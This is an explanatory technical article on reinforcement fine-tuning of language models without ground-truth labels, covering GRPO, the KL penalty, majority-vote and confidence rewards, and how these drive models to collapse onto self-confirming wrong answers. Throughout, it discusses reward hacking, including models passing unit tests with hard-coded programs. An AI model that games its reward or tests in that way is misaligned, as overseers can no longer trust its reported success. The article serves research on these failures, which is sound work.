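# Reward hacking in reinforcement fine-tuning without ground-truth labels, and the KL penalty toward a reference model

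## Background: reinforcement fine-tuning, GRPO and the reference model

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, after the model has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. The model writes several answers to each of many problems, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies first used the technique widely to make chatbots more helpful. Since late 2024, they have also used it to train models that reason at length about mathematics and programming. In that training, the scoring procedure usually compares the model's final answer with one known to be right.

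When known answers are not available, some researchers reward an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same problem. This can raise accuracy for a while, but it can also leave a model giving the same wrong answer every time. A standard precaution is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself. How much this helps depends on what the reward measures and on how the training algorithm applies the penalty.

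### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the response ends. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model in training is a policy, and π_θ(o | q) is the probability that it gives response o to question q, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

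A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, and the *reward* is the number that the scoring procedure assigns to it. In a game or in robotics, each action changes the situation for the next one. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual language-model case is simpler, because one prompt and one response make up the whole episode and a single reward covers every token in it.

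The basic update, the policy gradient, fits on one line:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π_θ(o | q)

The first factor, A, is the *advantage*, which is how much better this rollout scored than the policy's average for the question. The second factor is the direction in which to move the parameters so that response o becomes more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the size of A sets how strongly. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so if a wrong answer earns a high reward, the update makes it more likely.

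### Where the reward comes from

For some problems, a short program can compute the reward. Lambert gives the example of adding the prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The 77 is a *ground-truth label*, meaning a trusted reference answer. For programming tasks, the response can be checked with unit tests, which run the code on inputs with known outputs. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

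No such program exists for a request to explain opportunity cost, so developers train a second neural network, a *reward model*, on comparisons in which people or other models have marked the better of two responses. The reward model then assigns a score to any new response. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers settle for such substitutes because human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because qualities such as truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. A reward model's score is thus a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want.

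Optimising a proxy risks *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving, or at the expense of, what the reward was meant to measure. In a well-known case recounted in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), an agent in a racing game spun in circles to collect points and never completed the race. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal condition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one strictly higher while the true reward ranks it strictly lower. This condition establishes only that hacking is possible. Whether training finds the worse policy depends on the starting policy and how strongly training optimises the proxy.

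Learned reward models have a poor record under heavy optimization. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it kept neural reward models out of the training on reasoning problems because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale runs. It scored those problems with fixed rules instead, checking mathematical answers against labels and running code against test cases. It had no such rule for general helpfulness, so it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer might lead to reward hacking.

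Checkable rewards are less prone to over-optimisation, though they are still proxies. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimisation in domains with such rewards, and says this is why most developers don't use a reward model there. But language models have also passed unit tests with trivial or hard-coded programs that don't solve the general problem, an example that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* lists alongside the racing game. The gap between the reward and the goal is narrower when a problem has a single numerical answer. If the answer is 77, a response can reach it by bad reasoning, but no other number earns the reward.

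Ground-truth labels are often missing for the problems on which training would be most useful. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the shortage. Further improvement needs harder problems, and paying people to answer them reliably costs more than developers can sustain. And as models match or pass human experts in specialised fields, there may be nobody who can supply reliable answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the labels that do exist may be noisy. These problems motivate the use of rewards computed from the model's own outputs, such as a majority vote among its rollouts.

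### The GRPO objective

Most of the experiments on such rewards use *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a less compute-intensive variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was then the usual algorithm for this work. PPO estimates the policy's expected reward with an additional network, which is about the same size as the policy and has to be trained alongside it. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average reward of a group of rollouts sampled for the same question.

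For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the rollout receives the same value. Take eight rollouts of which five earn a reward of 1 and three earn 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each rewarded rollout has an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others −1.29. (This divides by G inside the standard deviation, the convention that Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, write out; some software divides by G − 1, which shrinks the numbers a little.) If only one of the eight earns the reward, its advantage is +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Rare success counts for more.

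If all eight rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. For this reason, Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each problem before training and kept only the problems that the model solved at least once and at most 15 times.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the algorithm maximises. Yao and colleagues show that with rewards of 0 and 1, and in the limit of large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of earning the reward on a question. Plain policy gradient maximises p itself. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is one half and about 10 when p is 0.99. GRPO therefore gives much more weight than plain policy gradient to the same small increase in p when the policy already gives the rewarded answer almost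 every time.

The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is the average over questions of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ { min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) }

The outer sum runs over the G rollouts and the inner sum over the Tᵢ tokens of rollout i. Inside the braces, the first term contains the reward signal and limits the size of each update. The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. PPO implementations usually subtract this penalty from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* puts it in the objective instead, so it does not affect the calculation of the advantages.

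### Three models and two limits

The formula involves three versions of the same language model. Training updates the current policy, π_θ. A slightly older version, π_old, generated the rollouts. The two differ because sampling is slow, so developers often take several update steps on one batch of rollouts before sampling another. The third version is the *reference model*, π_ref, a frozen copy usually from before reinforcement learning began.

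The symbol ρᵢₜ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under π_old. It equals 1 when work on a batch begins and moves away from 1 as the updates accumulate. *Clipping* removes the incentive to move it too far. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a well-rewarded rollout had a probability of 0.30 under π_old. Once its probability passes 0.36, the objective goes flat and the token no longer contributes an upward gradient. In a badly rewarded rollout, the downward gradient stops once the probability falls below 0.24. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the full gradient still applies and moves it back.

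Clipping limits the change only within one round of updates. The next batch comes from the updated policy, which becomes the new π_old, and the permitted range moves with it. In the example, the probability could rise from 0.30 to 0.36, then to 0.43, and reach about 0.75 after five rounds while staying within the permitted range in each round. The KL penalty measures distance from the fixed reference model, so it keeps growing as the policy drifts, however small the individual steps.

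In some recipes, clipping has little or no effect. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with a single gradient step per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping never takes effect and the KL penalty is the only one of the two limits still working. *DeepSeekMath* used one update per batch. *DeepSeek-R1* used more, but set ε to 10 in its first reinforcement stage, so clipping could limit increases only once the ratio reached 11 and could never limit decreases.

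### Measuring the drift

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that after some training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms,

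KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.311, so the order matters. This is one reason the divergence is not strictly a distance, although people in the field often call it "KL distance".

GRPO's KL term puts the policy first and the reference second, a direction known as reverse KL. It averages over the current policy's outputs, so the penalty is large when the policy gives a high probability to something the reference model considers unlikely. With two possible answers, if the policy gave 0.9 to one to which the reference gave only 0.01, the divergence would be 3.82. The penalty for dropping an answer is much smaller. If the reference gave the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a policy that dropped the second and always gave the first would have a divergence of just 0.51. The divergence in the opposite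 direction, from reference to policy, would be infinite because the policy gives zero probability to an answer the reference considers possible.

In practice, there are far too many possible responses to sum over, so training software estimates the divergence from the tokens in the rollouts. The weight β then scales this estimate. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, with 64 rollouts per question and a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, with 16 rollouts per question. In the two-answer example, the move from 0.6 to 0.9 would incur a penalty of about 0.009 with a β of 0.04 and 0.0002 with a β of 0.001.

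*DeepSeek-R1* also weakened the constraint by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore measured at most 400 steps of drift at a time and set no fixed limit on total drift over the 10,400 steps that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. That run trained against ground-truth answers, and its accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to Lambert, many later recipes for reasoning models have removed the penalty entirely.

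## How an agreement reward replaces the missing answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on problems with known answers. Without known answers, the reward must come from another quantity that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the policy's own rollouts can provide one. When a language model attempts the same mathematics problem many times, its most common answer is usually more reliable than a single attempt. *Label-free reinforcement learning* computes rewards from regularities like this instead of ground-truth labels. With an *agreement reward*, a rollout scores higher when its final answer matches those of the other rollouts.

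### The majority-vote loop

In the simplest form, the rollouts vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version Self-Rewarded Training. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of problems and sample a group of rollouts for each one from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer from each rollout. Prompts usually tell the model to put it in a box, so that a short program can find it.
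3. Take the most common answer in the group as the *pseudo-label*, which stands in for the missing ground-truth label.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every rollout whose answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
5. Update the policy with these rewards, then start again with the new policy.

From the fourth step on, the procedure is the same as with labels. The vote adds almost no computation, because labelled training already samples a group of rollouts for each problem. Shafayat and colleagues exclude rollouts without a readable answer from the vote, and skip the problem if no rollout has one. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, takes the vote over a larger group of 64 rollouts and uses 32 of them in the update.

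In the earlier problem of adding the prime numbers below 20, suppose that five of eight rollouts answer 77, two answer 78 because they count 1 as a prime, and one answers 60 because it leaves out 17, so the pseudo-label is 77. With five rewards of 1 and three of 0, GRPO again gives each of the five an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three −1.29. A program that checked the rollouts against the true answer would have produced the same advantages, because 77 is correct.

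Now suppose five rollouts count 1 as a prime and answer 78, while three answer 77. The pseudo-label becomes 78. The five wrong rollouts get +0.77, the three correct ones get −1.29, and the update makes the mistake more common.

A unanimous group gives no signal, because all its rewards are equal. Their standard deviation is then zero, so *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to it before dividing. Once the policy always gives the same answer to a problem, the vote can neither reinforce that answer further nor correct it. When all eight answers differ, the software has to break the tie. The rollout it picks gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, even though no other rollout gave the same answer.

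### Softer and broader measures of agreement

A majority vote treats every losing answer alike. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this throws away most of the information in the group, and that on hard problems the correct answer may well be in second place. One remedy is to reward each rollout by the frequency of its answer:

rᵢ = (number of rollouts with the same answer as rollout i) / G

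In the first example, the soft reward gives 0.625 to the rollouts that answered 77, 0.25 to those that answered 78 and 0.125 to the one that answered 60. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68, so answering 78 is penalised less than answering 60. Ye and colleagues use this reward and add 1 for any response with a readable boxed answer.

Counting matching answers works for numbers, but two explanations of a concept can agree without sharing a sentence. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, therefore sort responses into clusters by meaning, placing two in the same cluster if each implies the other. Their method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), rewards a response by the size of its cluster:

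rᵢ = |cluster containing response i| / G

For mathematics, EMPO clusters responses with simple text-matching rules, and the reward amounts to answer frequency. For free-form answers, it can use a small language model instead. EMPO reduces the *semantic entropy*, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of responses in cluster c. This entropy is 0.90 for the group split five, two and one, and zero for a unanimous group. EMPO skips problems with very high entropy, because the majority answer is unreliable there. It also skips problems whose entropy is already low, to limit overconfidence and reward hacking. Zhang, Wu and colleagues removed the KL penalty "for better performance".

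Agreement can also extend across different wordings of a question. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, pair each question with a paraphrase and sample a group of rollouts for each. Each group is then scored against the other's majority answer:

reward for rollout i on the original = 1 if its answer matches the paraphrase's majority, otherwise 0

reward for rollout i on the paraphrase = 1 if its answer matches the original's majority, otherwise 0

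If a paraphrase of the prime-number problem spells out that a prime has exactly two divisors, the majority answer to it may be 77 even when the original wording mostly produces 78. The rollouts that answered 78 to the original then receive no reward. The method was designed to guard against reward hacking, but it helps only where the two wordings don't lead to the same mistake.

Other label-free rewards use no vote at all. They measure how sure the policy is of each token as it writes. For a rollout y of T tokens, two common versions are

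self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ π_θ(· | q, y₍<t₎))

entropy reward = −(1/T) Σₜ H(π_θ(· | q, y₍<t₎))

Here, y₍<t₎ is the text before token t, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Both rewards rise as the policy concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Unlike voting, neither reward requires extracting and comparing final answers. He and colleagues point out that voting is hard to apply to the many general tasks that lack a clear answer format.

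### Early gains

*TTRL* trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers, and then measures accuracy on the same questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what the same training achieved with the true answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell slightly. (The AIME gain is 211% in relative terms. Some accounts give 159% instead, which matches the rise from 16.7% to 43.3% in slides by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues.)

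Part of such a gain may have little to do with reasoning. *TTRL* also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. Before training, though, the model scored lower on the easiest level (25.9%) than on the third (36.3%), which difficulty can't explain. With training, the average response on the easiest level shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The untrained model was probably failing many easy problems because it rambled or didn't present its answer properly, and training fixed that.

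Shafayat and colleagues ran a stricter test by measuring accuracy on problems outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on each of three datasets, with 16 problems per step and 32 rollouts per problem. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also included a KL penalty with a β of 0.001. With each dataset, average accuracy peaked at about double the base model's on two recent editions of AIME and a set of problems from AMC, an easier American competition.

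Training without labels reached essentially the same peak performance as training with labels when the training set was MATH or older AIME problems. On the third training set, DAPO, which is harder and has 17,398 problems, label-free training reached about 75% of the labelled run's final performance. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while the labelled run kept improving.

Ye and colleagues compared several label-free rewards by training three models on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table gives average accuracy (%) over nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

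| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 |
| Ground-truth labels | 35.6 | 43.9 | 31.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 41.4 | 30.9 |
| Vote across paraphrases | 34.7 | 41.3 | 30.5 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| Entropy | 33.5 | 41.2 | 27.7 |

The majority vote recovered between 75% and 83% of the gain from labels on each model. On Meta's Llama model, labels added only 3.5 points, and the two certainty rewards achieved almost nothing. The comparison somewhat favors the label-free methods. Where a run collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a validation set, and measuring that accuracy requires labels.

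### Why a wrong vote can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that training in *TTRL* raised the policy's accuracy above that of its original majority vote. Before training, a vote over 64 rollouts of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500. After training, single answers were right on 83.4%. A policy that had only learned to repeat its original majority answers could not have exceeded 66.4%, so it must have improved on problems where the vote was initially wrong.

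*TTRL* calls its explanation a "Lucky Hit". Even when the pseudo-label is wrong, a rollout with a different wrong answer still correctly receives no reward. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the pseudo-label was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched what the true answer would have given. The rollouts were so scattered that the most common answer made up just 16.6% of them on average. Most were wrong, disagreed with the pseudo-label and correctly received 0.

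This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because GRPO doesn't weigh all rewards equally, and a few wrong ones can set the direction of a group's update even when most are right. For example, if the correct answer is 77, two of eight rollouts might answer 78, one 77, and the other five give five different wrong numbers. The vote scores those five correctly, but each 78 gets an advantage of +1.73 and the 77 gets −0.58, so the update favours 78 and discourages the correct answer. With the true label, the 77 would have had an advantage of +2.65.

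Scattered answers can't explain the results of an experiment by He and colleagues. They sampled 64 responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to each problem in DAPO and found problems where more than 40% of the responses gave the same wrong answer. They then trained the model on 32 of these, using a vote of eight rollouts in place of each correct answer. In a few early steps, one or two of the 32 votes were correct, and after step 100 none were. The model became steadily more consistent in its mistakes. Even so, its accuracy rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 problems, none of which were in the training set.

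He and colleagues found similar transfer when they trained on one problem at a time, with an entropy reward instead of the vote. They chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. Training on any one of them corrected the model's answers to two other problems. These two were favourable cases, however, because in a separate test the model had also corrected itself on both when it trained on them directly. He and colleagues conclude that making the policy more confident helps on any problem where its confidence already tends to favour the right answer, even if the training problem isn't one of them.

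Wilson, Huang and Huang look instead at how training combines problems. Each update adds up the gradients from a whole batch and changes one shared set of parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, they found that less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on a problem came from that problem's own gradient, and the rest came from the other problems. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. They estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these.

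What matters, on this account, is whether the errors from different problems push in the same direction. If B gradients each have length s, and the average cosine between pairs of them is ρ, their sum has length

s √(B (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. The sum of 256 gradients of length 1 has a length of 16 if their average cosine ρ is 0, about 41 if ρ is 0.022, and 256 if ρ is 1. On Qwen3-4B-Base, gradients computed with true labels had an average cosine of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors introduced by voting had an average cosine of at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards, so as the batch grows, the useful part of the update adds up while the errors largely cancel.

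To test this, Wilson, Huang and Huang corrupted the true rewards for a fixed set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update kept the same direction as with clean labels, with an estimated cosine of 1.01. (Their correction for sampling noise can push an estimate slightly above 1.) They then flipped the same share by a rule, taking rewards from the longest correct responses and giving them to the shortest wrong ones. The cosine fell to 0.29, and to −0.13 when they flipped 31% this way. Majority voting gave a cosine of 1.00. A reward that on average tracks an answer's frequency, as the soft rewards do, gave 0.96, because it favours common answers on every problem. The extra information in a soft reward thus seems to come with a small systematic bias.

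The training results fit this account in part. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce. On all of MATH-500, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with labels. But the accuracy of a 64-rollout vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training, compared with 84.5% after training with labels. Majority-vote training mainly taught the policy to give its majority answer at the first attempt, while labels did more to change the majority answer. Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't close the gap, so something other than noise within each batch must cause it.

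These runs were short and used one model. Wilson, Huang and Huang expect voting to fail where the same misconception affects many problems, or where training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate. Their account also doesn't explain the 32-problem experiment, where nearly every label was wrong, leaving few correct ones to outweigh them. There is still no formal framework for predicting when majority-vote pseudo-labels are reliable, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

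### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards and measured the change on MATH-500. In the paper's first version, Shao and colleagues reported these gains:

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ground-truth labels | 29.1 |
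| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Deliberately incorrect labels | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The majority vote looks nearly as good as labels when compared with the untrained model, but its gain over random rewards was 5.7 points. Shafayat and colleagues and *TTRL* both report some of their largest gains on this same model.

Researchers disagree about the cause, and the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes it as an open question. Shao and colleagues blame the clipping in GRPO's objective, which they found can amplify behaviors from earlier training even when the reward is uninformative. One such behavior in this model is reasoning in code. Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. The review cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8%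 for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that the result depends on the strength of the starting model.

The effect at first seemed peculiar to Qwen. Random rewards did little for Llama models or for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens instead of problems, with rewards assigned by coin toss. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the training prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the random tokens nor the rewards could have taught these models any mathematics, so the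 training must have drawn out an ability they already had.

Low starting scores can exaggerate gains of this kind. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu critiqued several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing the reported accuracies with official or standardised evaluations of the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

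Random rewards may account for some of the improvement in the 32-problem experiment, which also used a Qwen model, but they are less likely to explain all of voting's effects. In gradient measurements by Wilson, Huang and Huang, majority-vote updates pointed in the same direction as updates from true labels, within the margin of error, on all five models tested, including two Llama models. Updates from random rewards had almost no relation to those from true labels.

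## What the agreement reward does to a single problem

Problems in a batch normally influence one another, but the effect of a vote on a problem in isolation is simple enough to work out exactly. That effect explains much of what agreement rewards do well and badly.

### A reward that moves with the policy

With a ground-truth label, the reward for an answer never changes. On the prime-number problem, 77 earns 1 and 78 earns 0 throughout training, whatever the policy does.

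When a majority vote sets the reward, the reward for answering 78 depends on how often the policy currently gives that answer. Suppose it answers 78 in 60% of rollouts and 77 in the other 40%. In a group of three rollouts, 78 wins the vote about 65% of the time, so the average update makes 78 more common. Once its share reaches 80%, it wins about 90% of the votes, so later updates are even more likely to reinforce it.

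### The average update for two answers

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the average update for a problem with two possible answers, A and B. Let p be the probability that the policy answers A. The policy generates three rollouts, and each one that gives the majority answer earns a reward of 1. Networks compute probabilities from *logits*, so the update acts on z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the two answers are equally likely. Before scaling by the step size, each rewarded A raises z by 1 − p and each rewarded B lowers it by p.

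Now take any one of the three rollouts. It answers A with probability p, and then earns the reward unless both of the others answer B, which has probability (1 − p)². It answers B with probability 1 − p, and then earns the reward unless both of the others answer A, which has probability p². The average update is therefore

F = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p[1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

If A were the ground-truth label, every A and no B would earn the reward, and the average update would be p(1 − p). The vote multiplies this by 2p − 1, which is positive when A leads and negative when B leads.

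| Probability of A | Average update, vote of three | Average update, A as fixed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.096 | +0.160 |
| 0.4 | −0.048 | +0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.250 |
| 0.6 | +0.048 | +0.240 |
| 0.8 | +0.096 | +0.160 |
| 0.95 | +0.043 | +0.048 |

Rewarding agreement with the ground-truth label makes A more likely from any starting point, while rewarding agreement with the majority vote reinforces whichever answer is already more likely. When the probability of A is exactly 0.5, the average update under the vote reward is zero, but even a slight imbalance grows.

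The push is strongest when the leading answer has a probability of about 0.79, and it weakens above that. The same change in z also moves p less as p approaches 1. According to this equation, p takes more than four times as long to go from 0.9 to 0.99 as from 0.6 to 0.9. Ding describes the problem as moving toward its current majority answer and then freezing.

Once the model has settled on a wrong answer, the mistake is hard to correct. If the correct answer has a probability of only 0.05, it wins a majority vote among three rollouts in fewer than 1% of groups. A ground-truth label would also give a weak training signal at that point, because correct rollouts are rare, but the signal would always favor the correct answer.

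### Group size and GRPO's normalisation

The calculation so far uses the plain policy gradient. With three rollouts, GRPO learns only from two-to-one splits, because it ignores unanimous groups. Each majority rollout has an advantage of +0.71 and the other has −1.41. Ding shows that GRPO's average update in this case is √2 × F at every value of p, so its normalisation makes the process about 1.4 times as fast without changing its shape.

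Larger groups change the shape as well. *Co-RL* (2026) gives a formula for GRPO's average update with K rollouts, of which C answer A:

G(p) = average of sign(C − K/2) × √(C(K − C)) / K

The sign is +1 when A wins the vote and −1 when B wins. At p = 0.6, the average update is 0.068 with three rollouts and 0.175 with eight. At p = 0.95, the averages are 0.060 and 0.117. The larger group makes the most difference when the two answers are close in probability, because a small group then often picks the less likely answer by chance. *Co-RL* proves that for any odd group size the direction of the average update depends only on whether p is above or below one half, and describes the process as self-confirming.

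More rollouts thus make the vote a better guide to what the policy prefers, which hurts when the policy prefers a wrong answer. If a problem has two possible answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.4, the correct answer wins 35% of votes among three rollouts but only about 5% among 64, the number that *TTRL* uses. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* explains that, with two possible answers and unlimited rollouts, the majority is right if a single rollout is right more than half the time, and wrong if it is right less than half the time.

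### When the leading answer is right, and when it is wrong

Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so the correct one can lead with much less than half of the rollouts. The most common answer still tends to take over. *SIMIT* (2026), which applies consensus rewards to models that work with images and text, shows that when the majority answer is wrong at the start, majority-vote training leaves the correct answer less likely than before. It also shows that an answer that starts with more than half of the probability is likely to keep its lead if the group of rollouts is large enough, however many other answers there are.

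Whether this helps overall depends on how often the leading answer is right. In a set of 100 problems with two possible answers each, the policy might give the correct answer with probability 0.6 on 70 problems and 0.4 on the other 30. A single rollout is then right 54% of the time on average. If training makes the policy always give its leading answer, accuracy rises to 70%. If the correct answer leads on only 45 problems, the same training lowers accuracy from 49% to 45%.

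In both cases, accuracy ends at the level a majority vote over many samples would have reached before training. *TTRL* exceeded that level on MATH-500, probably because in real training, updates on one problem also change the model's answers to others.

### A proof of collapse, and its gaps

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the result as a formal proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. A policy samples n responses to a prompt, and the most frequent response earns a reward of 1. The proposition holds that training drives the probability of the policy's most probable response to 1, and that reward hacking will follow if that response is wrong.

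The proof relies on simplifying assumptions. The policy is *tabular*, meaning that every possible response to every prompt has its own adjustable number, so training on one prompt can't affect another. The learning rate is small. The analysis also assumes a small coefficient on the KL penalty, and the proof leaves the penalty out altogether. (He and colleagues prove a similar theorem for an objective that includes the penalty.)

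Under these assumptions, Zhang, Yao and colleagues argue that each update raises the log-probability of y*. Because a log-probability can't exceed zero, they conclude that it converges to zero, meaning the probability of y* converges to 1. This argument has two gaps. First, they treat the winner of each vote as the policy's most likely response, but with three rollouts and a probability of 0.6, the two differ in 35% of groups. Second, a probability that rises with every update may still level off below 1, for example at 0.7.

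For two answers, the average update closes the second gap. It is zero only at probabilities of 0, one half and 1, so it keeps raising the probability of an answer that starts in the lead toward 1. *Co-RL* uses this reasoning in its proof. The first gap matters in practice when the two answers have similar probabilities. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.55, a vote of three goes against it about 43% of the time. A few unlucky groups can push its probability below one half, and from then on the average update lowers it further.

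### Experiments on one problem at a time

He et al. tested the voting reward on four problems from MATH-500, training a model on each one separately. They used 1,024 rollouts per step, so chance had almost no effect on the vote. The answer that was most common at the start grew from 7–15% of the rollouts to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps, and no other answer ever took the lead on any of the problems.

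On one problem, the leading answer's share grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. It was 6.6% at the first step, 7.4% at the fourth, 26% at the fifteenth, 80% at the twentieth and 99% at the fiftieth. The drift equation predicts roughly this course, and the result shows that a small lead can be enough for one answer to displace nearly all the others.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues tracked whether the model was right, rather than how common its leading answer was, as in the earlier runs. They picked 25 problems from MATH-500 at random and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each separately for 100 steps, with eight rollouts per step. After each step they checked the model's greedy answer, which is generated by always picking the most likely next token.

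On 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether the greedy answer was right and only made the model more confident in it. Of the other three, training turned a wrong answer into a right one on two and a right answer into a wrong one on the third.

This experiment didn't use a vote. Its reward was *trajectory-level entropy*, which in spite of its name is the average log-probability of the tokens in the rollout:

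r = (1/T) Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | q, y₍<t₎)

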